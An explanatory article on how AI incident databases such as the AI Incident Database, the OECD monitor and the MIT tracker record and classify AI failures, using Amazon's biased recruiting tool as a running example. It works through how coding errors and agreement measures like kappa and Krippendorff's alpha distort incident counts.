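# How classification schemes for AI incidents shape which failures get noticed

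## From AI failure to coded record

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system reportedly caused harm or nearly did. Exact definitions vary across databases and laws. Since about 2018, researchers have collected reports of these events, much as aviation authorities collect reports of crashes and near misses, because they expect engineers and regulators who can look up past failures to repeat fewer of them.

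Several thousand news stories are hard to learn from, so most databases label incidents using a classification scheme, or taxonomy, which is a set of defined categories, often arranged in levels. Assigning the labels is called coding, and the person or language model that does it is called a coder. Users can then count incidents by type and year. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), the 2026 World Disasters Report and Time magazine have both used the group's coded data to report on trends.

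Such counts raise two questions: whether inconsistent coding hides recurring failures, because one coder files the third case under a different heading from the first two, and how the categories should change as AI systems change. Both are easier to understand by following a single failure. It becomes a statistic in five steps, and information can be lost at each one: someone notices and reports it, an editor decides that it counts as an incident, the editor merges it with similar events or keeps it separate, a coder labels it, and a user searches or counts the labels.

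### The main databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in November 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. The database held 6,173 reports as of May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), a talk by the head of the organisation that runs it. Each report is a source document, usually a news article, and several can describe one event, so the number of incidents is lower, around 1,600.

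The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). Software rather than an editor collects news articles from around the world, groups those about the same event, and labels each group an incident or a hazard, with a short reason for the label.

The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also indexes public reports, using its own methods. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists AIID, AIM and AIAAIC as the only incident databases intended to capture publicly available data on AI harms and issues.

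The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from AIID and codes them with a language-model pipeline. The pipeline had coded 1,600 incidents by November 2026, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* page. Any incident that AIID's submitters and editors missed is therefore missing from the tracker too.

### From event to record

In 2014 Amazon's engineers began building software to score job applicants from one to five stars. The models were trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. They marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and graduates of certain women's colleges, and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which male engineers used more often. The team tried to correct this but could not rule out that the system would discriminate in other ways, and reportedly lost the project at the start of 2017.

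The public learned about Amazon's recruiting tool in October 2018 from a Reuters story, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which drew on five people familiar with the effort. Had those five kept quiet, the best-known case of a biased hiring algorithm would probably not be in any database. Failures that go unreported are the first and largest loss, and no classification scheme can recover them. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database (AIID), told Time that all the reporting in the world covers a fraction of the AI harms people experience. The AIID's early collection was narrowed further by its search method. According to the database, volunteers ran Google searches and opened promising links from the first three pages of results.

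Reported cases are often missing facts too. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that outsiders seldom learn which model a company used or how many people were affected, and that even developers may not have the logs. Mandatory reporting would supply some of the missing information, but not all of it.

Next, an editor decides whether the report describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five criteria: whether there was a specific event, whether the editor can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause what happened, whether there was harm or a credible near miss beyond ordinary inconvenience, and whether the evidence is adequate. A hazard with no qualifying event goes into a separate class called "issues". A study that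 shows a statistical pattern of discrimination but no identifiable cases is an issue. Neither class normally includes model errors confined to testing or complaints about a chatbot outage, even thousands of them.

It is unclear whether Amazon's tool meets this test. Fortune (2018) printed a statement from the company that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. If that is right, no applicant lost a job because of it, and the case looks like a model error during testing, which the guide excludes by default. The summary on the AI Incident Database's *Incident 37* page attributes a weaker claim to Amazon, that recruiters never relied *solely* on the tool. In that case, the tool may well have disadvantaged women. The database records allegations without settling them, so the case stays in, but a strict editor who had read only the Fortune article could have rejected it.

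McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) reported in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that, two years after AIID's launch, its review queue had a backlog of material that was informative about where AI can do harm but did not meet the criteria for an incident. Harms spread thinly over many people are the hardest to judge against these criteria. AIID does have a record on YouTube's recommendations, which allegedly showed election-fraud videos disproportionately to people who already doubted the election, but Paeth and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether any individual viewer suffered direct harm.

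The Amazon record contains 34 reports but counts as one incident. The reports include a 2021 article on New York City's plan to regulate hiring algorithms and a 2022 BBC story about a Cambridge study of recruitment tools in general, so their number reflects how long journalists kept citing the case more than how bad it was.

Merging reports about one event is uncontroversial, but merging several events into one record can hide how often a failure recurs. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, is a single AIID incident, though one could defend counting every family. Another single record covers a US regulator's probe into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, so anyone who counts records will count those accidents as one.

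AIID classes some repeated failures as "variants". A variant is a distinct event that involves the same AI system as a known incident and has similar causes and harms. An event must normally meet all three criteria, and when the system is unknown, the guide recommends a looser "related incident" link. This is prudent, but it means that whether a repeat is recognized depends on whether a journalist named the product.

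AIM can record similar failures separately. The OECD's *Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrest and Jailing* (2023) covers the case of Randal Reid, whom Louisiana police had jailed for nearly a week over a theft in a state he had never visited, after facial recognition software picked him out. A separate OECD record, *Pregnant Woman Wrongfully Arrested After Faulty Facial Recognition Match in Detroit* (2023), covers the similar arrest of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant. The written explanation for Woodruff's label mentions multiple wrongful arrests based on the same technology, but a program counting incident labels would not detect that the failure recurs.

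Dates are a smaller problem. The AI Incident Database (AIID) dates the Amazon incident to 10 August 2016. An early preview copy of its page on the incident gives 2015 as the year Amazon scrapped the tool, Fortune gives early 2017, and the news broke in 2018. A chart of discrimination incidents by year could defensibly place this one in any of those four years.

### What the codes ask

Once an incident is recorded, a coder labels it. Most schemes classify incidents by either the harm the system did or the cause of that harm, and one does not necessarily predict the other. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) applied both kinds of label to 499 incidents and found that most arose from how people used the system but harmed people other than the users.

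Coders using CSET's AI Harm Taxonomy separate tangible harm, which is observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which usually cannot be observed directly and often depends on social norms. They also separate harm that occurred from near misses and from harm that might still occur. For the edition described on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page, two annotators classify every incident independently before peer review. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* advises each user to customise the underlying framework, so two datasets built on it can define their categories differently. AIAAIC also has a harm taxonomy, designed with the general public in mind.

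MIT's domain taxonomy divides seven broad domains, such as "Discrimination & toxicity", into 23 subdomains, such as "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" (1.1). Having two levels is useful because some mistakes in choosing a subdomain don't change the domain. The Amazon tool is classified under 1.1, but 1.3, "Unequal performance across groups", fits about as well because its definition includes biased training data leading to unequal outcomes. Both subdomains belong to the same domain, so the choice between them doesn't affect a count of whole domains.

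Other confusions remain at every level because the seven domains sort incidents by different criteria. "Discrimination & toxicity" names a harm, "Malicious actors & misuse" a kind of culprit, and "AI system safety, failures & limitations" something close to a cause. A face recognition error that sends an innocent Black man to jail is both discrimination and a failure to perform reliably, so the coder has to pick one. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page gives counts for 988 incidents. The largest subdomain, with 253, is 7.3, "Lack of capability or robustness", whose definition would cover nearly any malfunction.

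That makes 7.3 rather like a residual category, the "other" or "unclear" label for whatever fits nowhere else, though none of the 23 subdomains is officially one. MIT's separate causal taxonomy does have an "Other" for each of its three questions, each with between 8 and 12 incidents. "Other" covers both cases where no listed answer is right and cases where the coder can't tell, so a rise in its count could come from a new kind of failure or just from vaguer journalism.

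The causal taxonomy consists of facets, which are questions that a coder answers independently. They ask whether the main cause was an AI or a human, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each question also allows the answer "Other", so only nine definitions are needed for 27 combinations. But facets help a search only if the answers divide the records. Amazon's tool has the values "AI" (699 incidents), "Unintentional" (560) and "Post-deployment" (958). At least 241 and at most 560 incidents must have all three values, so a user who filters on them learns little more than that the incidents were accidents.

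Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), which AIID hosts, goes further into the machinery. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, built it around three lists: what the system was for, what technology it used, and which technical failure caused the harm. News stories nearly always reveal the goal. They seldom reveal the rest, so the coder infers it:

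1. The coder labels the goal and pulls up earlier incidents with the same goal.
2. The technologies that earlier coders assigned to those incidents, together with expert knowledge, suggest the likely technology here.
3. With goal and technology settled, the coder consults the earlier incidents again to arrive at the likely failure causes.

Every label also gets a confidence mark, "known" or "potential", and a supporting passage from the reports. In the first 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels were marked "potential", and the average incident had 3.78 failure causes.

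This is an honest way to treat thin evidence. But because coders look at old labels before choosing new ones, an early mistake can spread to later incidents, and some of the agreement between coders will be imitation. Coding an incident took 20 to 30 minutes when the coder had to create new labels and 3 to 5 when suitable ones existed, so a tired coder would be tempted to reuse an existing label for a new kind of failure.

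GMF also doesn't cover a large part of the database, because the causes it lists are technical and a deepfake generator used by a fraudster may be working perfectly. "Malicious actors & misuse" is the largest MIT domain, with 283 of the 988 incidents. According to McGregor's talk, misuse becomes a security incident when the hosted model was supposed to refuse the request. The coder then needs to know the vendor's rules as well as what happened.

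Nobody centrally reconciles the different schemes. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* leaves each scheme to its contributors. When the database announced its first taxonomy, it said that it offers no single canonical truth about incidents, since reasonable people will classify them differently.

### One tool under two schemes

The clearest worked example of GMF coding is a translation error. In 2017 a Palestinian man posted "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, the site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him. The goal label, "Translation", leads the coder to two older incidents. In one, Google Translate paired "he" with "hardworking" and "she" with "lazy". In the other, a popular Chinese app produced a racial slur. From these, the coder identifies two failure causes, "Limited Training Data" and "Distributional Bias".

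A coder who applied GMF to Amazon's recruiting tool would most plausibly choose "Distributional Bias" too, since the models learned from résumés that came mostly from men. The tool would then share a category with Facebook's mistranslated greeting. A scheme based on what happened to the victim would separate them, grouping the Facebook case with Reid's and Woodruff's under wrongful arrest and Amazon's with other discrimination cases. The table shows what a search on each label would return. The first count and those for the causal facets come from AIID's page on the MIT taxonomy, and the GMF counts come from its *GMF* page.

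| Label for Amazon's tool | Question | Incidents with the label | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT 1.1, "Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation" | What harm? | 115 | Other unequal treatment, whatever the technology |
| MIT causal: "AI", "Unintentional", "Post-deployment" | Why, in broad terms? | 699, 560 and 958 | Accidents of nearly every kind |
| GMF, "Distributional Bias" (the plausible choice) | Why, technically? | 39 known, 25 potential | Facebook's mistranslation |

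Both groupings are valid. A regulator who worries about women's access to jobs wants the harm label. An engineer about to train a model on lopsided historical data would learn more from the cause label, including from cases unrelated to hiring. The engineer is looking for a failure mode, a particular way of going wrong that can recur across systems and places. A database coded only for harm scatters cases of the same failure mode across different categories.

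The Amazon page also shows how unreliable individual codes can be. Its CSETv0 label for autonomy is "Medium", which is for a system that makes a decision under human oversight, while "low" is for decision support. A tool that gives recruiters a star rating sounds like decision support, and the AI Incident Database's editors evidently thought so too. Their Japanese-language *Incident 37* page, in a copy from November 2026, lists "AI-enabled decision support systems" among the implicated systems but still has the "Medium" label. The section for CSETv1, the newer harm scheme, contains only the incident's number and no harm label.

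### Searching and counting

In the last step, a user searches for incidents using either a free vocabulary, meaning whatever words people happened to write, or a controlled one. The headlines on the Amazon page include "recruiting tool", "hiring algorithm", "resume-reading AI" and "sexist AI", so a user who searches for one phrase misses articles that use another. Software can reduce this problem by comparing whole texts. Broce, Olson and Scott-Hakanson (2022), in *Using AI to Connect AI Incidents*, built AIID a tool for linking related incidents and catching duplicates. For Amazon's recruiting tool, the "similar incidents" the site selects by textual similarity are an AI beauty judge that was biased against dark skin, a biased sentiment analyser, and an item from 1998 headed "Racist AI behaviour is not a new problem". All three are plausible matches as stories about bias, but none has hiring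 in its title.

A controlled vocabulary is a fixed list of permitted terms with rules for their use. AIID's tags for companies, systems and harmed groups work this way, with one canonical name for each entity and abbreviations and spelling variants as aliases. GMF is only partly controlled, because its labels are defined but coders can add new ones. A controlled vocabulary groups synonyms under one term, but it lags behind the technology until somebody revises it.

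Recall is the share of relevant records that a search finds, and precision is the share of found records that are relevant. Suppose the AI Incident Database (AIID) held 20 incidents of biased hiring software and coders had put 16 of them under MIT 1.1. A search on that label returns 115 incidents, so recall would be 16 out of 20, or 80 per cent, and precision would be 16 out of 115, or about 14 per cent. The user would find most of the relevant incidents but would have to read through 99 others. Narrow tags have the opposite problem. AIID's *Amazon applicants* page lists only Amazon's incident, so its precision is perfect, but it does not show a user whether other employers had the same trouble.

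The AI Incident Database's editors have been working on this. An older version of the Amazon record used the tag "female applicants", which could have collected cases from other employers. "Women applying to Amazon" and "Amazon applicants" later replaced it. The 2026 guide tells editors to pair every specific tag with a reusable class, and by November the Amazon record had gained "Women" and "Enterprise AI systems". But the guide does not require editors to research missing system tags for every old incident they edit. For a while, then, a search on one of the newer classes will tend to find recent incidents more reliably than old ones, and the number of incidents under a tag can rise without any new incidents having occurred.

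A user who reads a total off a chart cannot discard bad records the way a user reading search results can. MIT counts a system as deployed once end users, rather than just developers, are using it. If Amazon's statement to the press was accurate, its recruiting tool never reached that stage, and the label "Post-deployment" is wrong. Moving that one record would lower the post-deployment total of 958 by about a tenth of a per cent and raise the pre-deployment total of 22 by nearly 5 per cent.

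## How coding errors distort counts

One wrong label can visibly change the count of a small category, and an error rate too small to notice in a large category can badly distort the count of a rare one. Worked examples with invented numbers can show how coding errors distort a count, but finding out how often this happens requires tests on real coders.

No one has a set of correct labels for AI incidents, so researchers can rarely observe coding errors directly. Instead, they look for disagreements between two coders who label the same incidents independently, since at least one coder has usually made a mistake when their labels differ.

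### Comparing two lists of terms

Librarians worked on this problem first, because an indexer gives each document several terms and two indexers seldom choose the same list. They mostly use two formulas for inter-indexer consistency. Hooper's measure, from 1965, divides the number of terms both indexers used by the number of distinct terms either used. Rolling's measure, from *Indexing consistency, quality and efficiency* (1981), divides twice the number of shared terms by the combined length of the two lists.

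Hooper = shared terms / (shared terms + terms only A used + terms only B used)

Rolling = 2 × shared terms / (all A's terms + all B's terms)

Suppose one coder gives an incident five terms, another gives it four, and three are the same. They have used six distinct terms, so Hooper's measure is 3/6, or 50 per cent. Rolling's is (2 × 3)/(5 + 4), or 67 per cent. Because the same coding produces different figures, anyone comparing two studies has to check which formula each one used. Medelyan (2009) gives the conversion, Hooper = Rolling / (2 − Rolling), and notes that the choice seems to come down to personal preference. Statisticians know these formulas as the Jaccard and Dice coefficients, and Rolling's is also the F1 score that machine-learning researchers use to combine precision and recall.

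The result also depends on what counts as a match. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva (2011), in *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency*, gave half a point for near misses. In their example, one indexer chose three terms and another chose four. Both chose "Librarianship", and one had "Biomedical journals" where the other had "Scientific journals". Hooper's measure is 27 per cent (1.5/5.5) with the half point and 17 per cent (1/6) without it. Tonta (1991), in *A Study of Indexing Consistency*, compared subject headings from two national libraries and found average consistency of 16 per cent for exact matches and 36 per cent for partial ones.

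For counting incidents, the strict figure is the relevant one, because a chart that tallies labels has no way to give half credit.

Because some terms matter more than others, Zunde and Dexter (1969), in *Indexing consistency and quality*, proposed a measure that gives indexers more credit for agreeing on the important ones. Medelyan considers this weighting unnecessary with three or more indexers, because a term that most of them chose already raises the average.

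### Correcting for chance

When coders pick one label from a short list, they will sometimes agree by luck. Kappa is a family of measures that subtracts the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In Cohen's kappa, the best-known version, chance agreement depends on how often each coder uses each label. The analyst multiplies the two coders' rates of use for each label, then adds up the products.

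Suppose two coders check 100 incidents for a rare failure. Both flag the same 5 incidents, each flags 5 more that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 85. They agree on 90 of the 100 incidents, but most of that agreement could arise by chance. Each coder flagged 10 per cent of the incidents, so by chance alone they would both flag 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass over 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9). Chance agreement is therefore 82 per cent, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Of the 15 incidents that at least one coder flagged, both flagged only 5.

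Raw agreement is high because both coders marked the same 85 incidents negative. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) shows that raw agreement is an average of agreement on positives and agreement on negatives, weighted by how common each is. Here the coders' agreement is 50 per cent on positives and 94 per cent on negatives, but the negatives get nine-tenths of the weight. If someone added 9,900 irrelevant incidents and both coders marked them all negative, raw agreement would rise to 99.9 per cent without either coder getting any better at finding the failure. Kappa would rise only to 0.50.

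| Measure, for the same 100 incidents | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | (5 + 85) / 100 | 90% |
| Agreement on positives (Rolling's formula) | 2 × 5 / (10 + 10) | 50% |
| Shared flags out of all flagged (Hooper's formula) | 5 / 15 | 33% |
| Kappa, with chance as a fair coin | (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 | 0.44 |

The two kappas differ because they define chance agreement differently. One assumes that a guessing coder would flag half of all incidents, and Cohen's assumes that a guessing coder would flag as many as the real one did. The choice makes little difference in an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, in which two obstetricians read 20 fetal heart traces and abnormal traces are common. Three definitions of chance give kappas of 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. For a rare category, the choice can turn a mediocre result into an impressive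 one, so "a kappa of 0.80" means little unless the report names the version.

Some statisticians think Cohen's kappa is too low when a category is rare. If each coder had flagged 50 incidents instead of 10, the same 90 per cent raw agreement would have produced a kappa of 0.80. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* sets out the objection that coders who put most cases in one class may both be right, but their kappa doesn't reflect this. Kappa's model of chance is also odd because it assumes that coders guess at every incident, and real coders don't.

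This objection is fair when judging the coders' competence, but it has less force when counting the rare category. That count consists entirely of flags, and half of the cases each coder flagged were not flagged by the other. It is therefore sensible to publish agreement for each category separately. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, which extends kappa to schemes with several labels per case and several levels, also recommends checking each category's contribution, because the total can hide a poor one.

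### Ordered labels and absent coders

Plain kappa treats all disagreements equally. This is unreasonable for ordered labels, such as low, medium and high autonomy, where confusing neighbours is a smaller mistake than confusing the extremes. Weighted kappa uses the same formula but gives partial credit. *Analysis of the Weighted Kappa and Its Maximum with Markov Moves* defines the weights generally, giving an exact match 1 and any other pair of labels a number that is at least 0 but less than 1. The analyst applies the weights to both observed and chance agreement.

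Suppose two coders rate 30 incidents on a three-level scale, and each uses every level 10 times. They agree on 22 and are one level apart on the other 8. Plain kappa is 0.60. With linear weights, one-level disagreements get half credit, so observed agreement is 26/30, chance agreement is 0.56, and kappa is 0.70. With quadratic weights, they get three-quarters credit and kappa is 0.80. If all 8 disagreements had been between low and high, plain kappa would still be 0.60, but the linear and quadratic versions would fall to 0.40 and 0.20.

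A medical example in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability* shows the same pattern. Agreement between two experts' readings is 0.55 without weights, 0.66 with linear weights and 0.77 with quadratic weights. *Kappa statistic considerations in evaluating inter-rater reliability between two raters* recommends reporting both the linear and quadratic figures when some disagreements matter more than others.

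Weights can also be used with unordered labels. An analyst testing the MIT taxonomy could give half credit when coders choose different subdomains of the same domain, as they might well do for Amazon's recruiting tool. This would be reasonable if the published chart shows only the seven domains, but if it shows all 23 subdomains, the half credit would make the coding look more reliable than it is.

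Krippendorff's alpha covers the same ground from the side of disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In the smallest example in Krippendorff (2011), *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, two observers, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1. They differ on four, so observed disagreement is 0.40. Between them they used fourteen 0s and six 1s. If those 20 labels were paired at random, the expected share of mismatched pairs would be 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.442, or 0.095. Meg and Owen agree on 60 per cent of the items, but that is only slightly more than expected by chance, so their labels are very unreliable.

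With two coders and plenty of data, alpha is close to kappa. For the 100 incidents above, it is 0.45. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of coders and with missing labels, which is useful for a database where volunteers each code a different part of the collection. Krippendorff's larger example has four observers, 12 items and 7 missing labels out of 48. The calculation discards an item that only one observer labelled, because there is no second label to compare, and keeps everything else. Alpha is 0.74 if the labels are plain names, 0.82 if they are ranks and 0.85 if they are numbers on a scale. As with kappa, a reported alpha needs a note on how the analyst measured the distance between labels.

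### From error rates to counts

Users of a database see only totals, not comparisons between pairs of coders. Calculating how coding errors change a total requires two measures from medical testing. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that get the label. Specificity is the share of all other incidents that correctly don't get it.

A recorded total has two parts. Coders catch some of the true cases, which is sensitivity times the number of true cases. They also attach the label wrongly to some of the rest, which is one minus specificity, times the number of incidents that are not true cases. Together:

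recorded = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (total − true)

Suppose a database holds 1,000 incidents, of which 10 are true cases of some failure. Coders recognize 80% of the true cases (a sensitivity of 0.8) and wrongly attribute the failure to 2% of the other incidents (a specificity of 0.98). They would then record 0.8 × 10 + 0.02 × 990 = 27.8 cases, or about 28. This is nearly three times the true number, and about 20 of the 28 are false.

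If the true cases double to 20 while the total stays at 1,000, the recorded count rises by 28 per cent to about 36, made up of 16 true cases and 19.6 false labels. Someone watching the chart would see a modest increase in a failure that had become twice as common. The percentage rise is small because the count already included about 20 false labels, and that number hardly changes.

Most of this distortion comes from false labels. If specificity were perfect and sensitivity stayed at 0.8, the count would still show the doubling, rising from 8 to 16. If coders instead caught every true case but kept making false attributions at the old rate, the count would rise by only 33 per cent. For a rare category, a team with a limited budget for checking should therefore start by rereading the 28 incidents that have the label, which is also far less work than looking for 2 missed cases among the other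 972.

The floor also grows with the database. Suppose the total doubles to 2,000 because journalists write more about AI, while the number of true cases stays at 10. Coders with the same error rates would record about 48 cases instead of 28, a rise of 72 per cent with no additional true cases. Dividing by the total only partly corrects this. The recorded share falls from 2.8 to 2.4 per cent, while the true share halves from 1 to 0.5 per cent.

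Rearranging the formula gives a correction, which epidemiologists call the Rogan-Gladen estimator:

true share = (recorded share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first example, the corrected share is (0.0278 + 0.98 − 1) / 0.78, or 0.01, which recovers the 10 true cases. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, explains that the correction fails if coders attach the label to true cases and to other incidents at the same rate. The denominator is then zero, and the recorded share carries no information about the true share.

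For a rare category, misjudging the coders' specificity by one percentage point is enough to make the estimated count useless. If a specificity of 0.98 gives an estimate of 10 true cases, an analyst who assumes 0.99 would estimate about 23, and one who assumes 0.97 would estimate minus 3.

Edwards and colleagues' example has this weakness. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3 per cent) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The corrected estimate was 2.4 per cent, which is smaller than its standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The specificity used in the correction came from a separate study that included only 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive. If that person had tested negative, the corrected estimate would have been nearly 6 per cent.

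Speybroeck, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2012), in *Misclassification errors in prevalence estimation*, note that the true share, the sensitivity and the specificity are three unknowns in a single equation. They prefer a Bayesian method, in which the analyst enters a range of plausible values for sensitivity and specificity and gets a range for the true share. In their illustration, a test with a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent finds 24 per cent of 500 people positive. If those values are exact, the true share lies between about 15 and 26 per cent. If sensitivity could be from 70 to 90 per cent and specificity from 85 to 95 per cent, the range widens to between 11 and 29 per cent. The method never produces a negative share, but its answer depends heavily on the ranges the analyst enters.

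An AI incident database could get such ranges by having experts carefully recode a sample. But if a failure makes up 1 per cent of the database, a random sample of 100 incidents would contain one true case on average, which is far too few to estimate sensitivity. The experts' opinion would also be a weaker reference than medicine's reference tests, which are close to the truth, because the experts would rely on the same thin news stories as the original coders.

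### One failure under four labels

The formula covers one category at a time, so it doesn't show where the missed cases went. This matters a good deal for recurring failures.

Suppose 40 incidents share one failure mode, and an analyst has set an alarm for any label that reaches 20. The alarm would go off if coders gave all 40 incidents the same label, but not if they split them evenly over four labels, because each label would get only 10. At a steady five incidents a month, a single label would reach 20 after four months, while four labels would take sixteen months, by which time there would have been 80 incidents.

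The even split is the worst case. If half of the incidents went to one label, that label would reach 20. But labels in real databases already contain incidents. Ten more in MIT's largest subdomain would be an increase of 4 per cent, which few readers of a chart would notice.

Careful coders can still scatter similar incidents across categories. For example, four reasonable people could file four wrongful arrests after face recognition errors in different ways. Even if coders agree perfectly, a scheme that sorts by harm can scatter cases that share only a cause.

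Scattering does much less harm to someone who is searching. A user who selects all four labels finds all 40 incidents but has to read more irrelevant ones. If each label holds 100 incidents, the user reads 400 to find 40. Reich and Biever, in *Indexing Consistency*, compared how two organizations had indexed the same documents from the same thesaurus, and concluded that searchers often need broad strategies to find enough relevant documents. But a user who searches this way already suspects that the failure exists and can guess where coders might have put it. An alarm is meant to catch failures that nobody is looking for yet, and an alarm set on single labels can't make up for scattering by combining them.

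Combining the counts for several labels partly fixes this. If all four labels belong to one domain, the domain total includes all 40 incidents. But it also includes every other incident in the domain, so the threshold has to be higher and the failure has to be larger to stand out.

### Random and systematic error

Coders make both random and systematic errors. A tired coder may pick any wrong label, while one who has misunderstood a definition will keep picking the same wrong label. Random errors can also distort counts, because they do not always cancel out.

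Coding errors cancel out only if as many incidents enter a category by mistake as leave it. Suppose a database has 900 accidents and 100 cases of misuse, and coders mistake one for the other 10 per cent of the time in either direction. Misuse loses 10 incidents and gains 90, so its count rises from 100 to 180, while the count of accidents falls from 900 to 820. Random error has made the rarer category look 80 per cent larger than it is, and the two categories look closer in size than they are.

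Coders' habitual errors can be less harmful if they stay constant. If coders miss half of all true cases every year and never apply the label wrongly, a rise from 100 cases to 200 appears as a rise from 50 to 100, so the count is too low but the trend is correct. If new instructions instead raise sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.8 while the number of true cases stays at 100, the count rises from 50 to 80, a 60 per cent increase caused entirely by the change in coding. A new coder, or a new version of the language model that does the coding, can have the same effect.

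Counts can depend heavily on who does the coding. In a hypothetical example from Vanbelle and colleagues, five experienced obstetricians read the same 20 heart traces and call 6, 6, 9, 7 and 12 of them abnormal. A hospital that replaced the first doctor with the last would record twice as many abnormal results.

A single agreement figure cannot show whether coders disagree at random or because one consistently flags more incidents than the other. In the example of the 100 incidents, each coder flagged 10, so their totals match. If instead both flag the same 5, but one flags 10 more and the other flags no others, their totals are 15 and 5. Raw agreement is still 90 per cent, and Cohen's kappa rises slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46.

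In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta demonstrated a related problem for machine learning, where many researchers treat a kappa of 0.8 as proof that labels are good enough. They simulated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels as a fallible coder might, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the items. They then scored its predictions for the other 1,000 against the corrupted labels, as a researcher would have to, and against the true ones.

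The simulated coder's random mistakes had little effect on the network's predictions, and its real accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy. But when the coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Its predictions then matched the coder's mistakes, which made the measured accuracy too high. If the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with a kappa above 0.8.

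The simulation concerns classifiers, but the accompanying advice to examine coders' disagreements also applies to counts. Reidsma and Carletta suggest setting aside the items on which coders agree and testing whether, among the rest, one coder's label predicts the other's. If it does, the coders have labeling habits. A negative result doesn't rule such habits out, because the test may have been too small to detect them. For counts, an even simpler check is to compare how often each coder uses each label.

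### Agreement and correctness

Coders can agree on a wrong label, and no formula for measuring agreement can fix that limitation. Cooper (1969), in *Is interindexer consistency a hobgoblin?*, disputed the common assumption that consistent indexing is good indexing. He stated two hypotheses about how consistency and quality might be connected and built a counterexample that refuted both. He concluded that measurements of consistency would have little meaning as clues to quality until someone derived equations for the relationship.

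Hjørland (2006), in *Consistency in Knowledge Organization*, gives the example of indexers who rely on a document's title instead of reading it, and so tend to agree with each other but do bad work. Coders of AI incidents could easily rely on headlines in the same way. Several headlines about Amazon's recruiting tool called it sexist or biased, so coders who read only headlines would agree that it was a case of discrimination. They would also agree that the tool had been deployed, because the headlines don't mention Amazon's denial that it was.

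Cooper's objection is more pressing when language models do the coding. Two runs of one model have the same training, so they tend to make the same mistakes, where two people would misunderstand different things. A high kappa between the runs is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

*A framework for evaluating automatic indexing or classification* (Golub, Soergel and colleagues, 2016) describes Rolling's distinction between indexing quality, effectiveness and consistency. Quality is whether the terms represent the document accurately, effectiveness is whether a search retrieves the document whenever it is relevant, and consistency is whether indexers choose the same terms. Rolling showed that the three don't necessarily rise and fall together. He still suggested using consistency to judge indexing where no reference answers exist, as is the case for nearly every AI incident database.

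Golub and colleagues endorse Soergel's earlier formulation that high consistency is necessary for high correctness but not sufficient. It is necessary because, if each incident has one right label, at most one of two coders who disagree can be right. If two coders agree on 60 per cent of incidents, their average accuracy can therefore be at most 80 per cent, and it reaches 80 only if every shared label is correct and one coder is right in every dispute. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva report that measured consistency among library indexers has mostly been 60 per cent or lower, although indexers choose several terms per document, so the 80 per cent limit doesn't apply exactly.

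Disagreement between coders can distort a count even when neither has made an error, because some incidents may have two correct labels. Suppose the two coders who found 15 and 5 cases in the same 100 incidents both read the definition reasonably. If the first codes this year's incidents and the second codes next year's, the database will show a two-thirds fall in a failure that is just as common as before.

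## Experiments on how consistently people index documents

Librarians have compared indexers with one another since the 1960s, so they have decades more evidence about inconsistent labelling than anyone has for AI incidents. The most useful experiments were unplanned.

### Articles indexed twice

MEDLINE is the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical articles. Its indexers describe each article with Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a controlled vocabulary that had 27,455 main terms by 2015. Funk and Reid (1983), in *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE*, found 760 articles from 42 journal issues that the library had accidentally indexed twice. They compared the two sets of terms for each article using Hooper's measure, which is the number of terms that appear in both sets divided by the number of distinct terms across the two. The indexers had no reason to expect a comparison,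 so the results reflect everyday practice.

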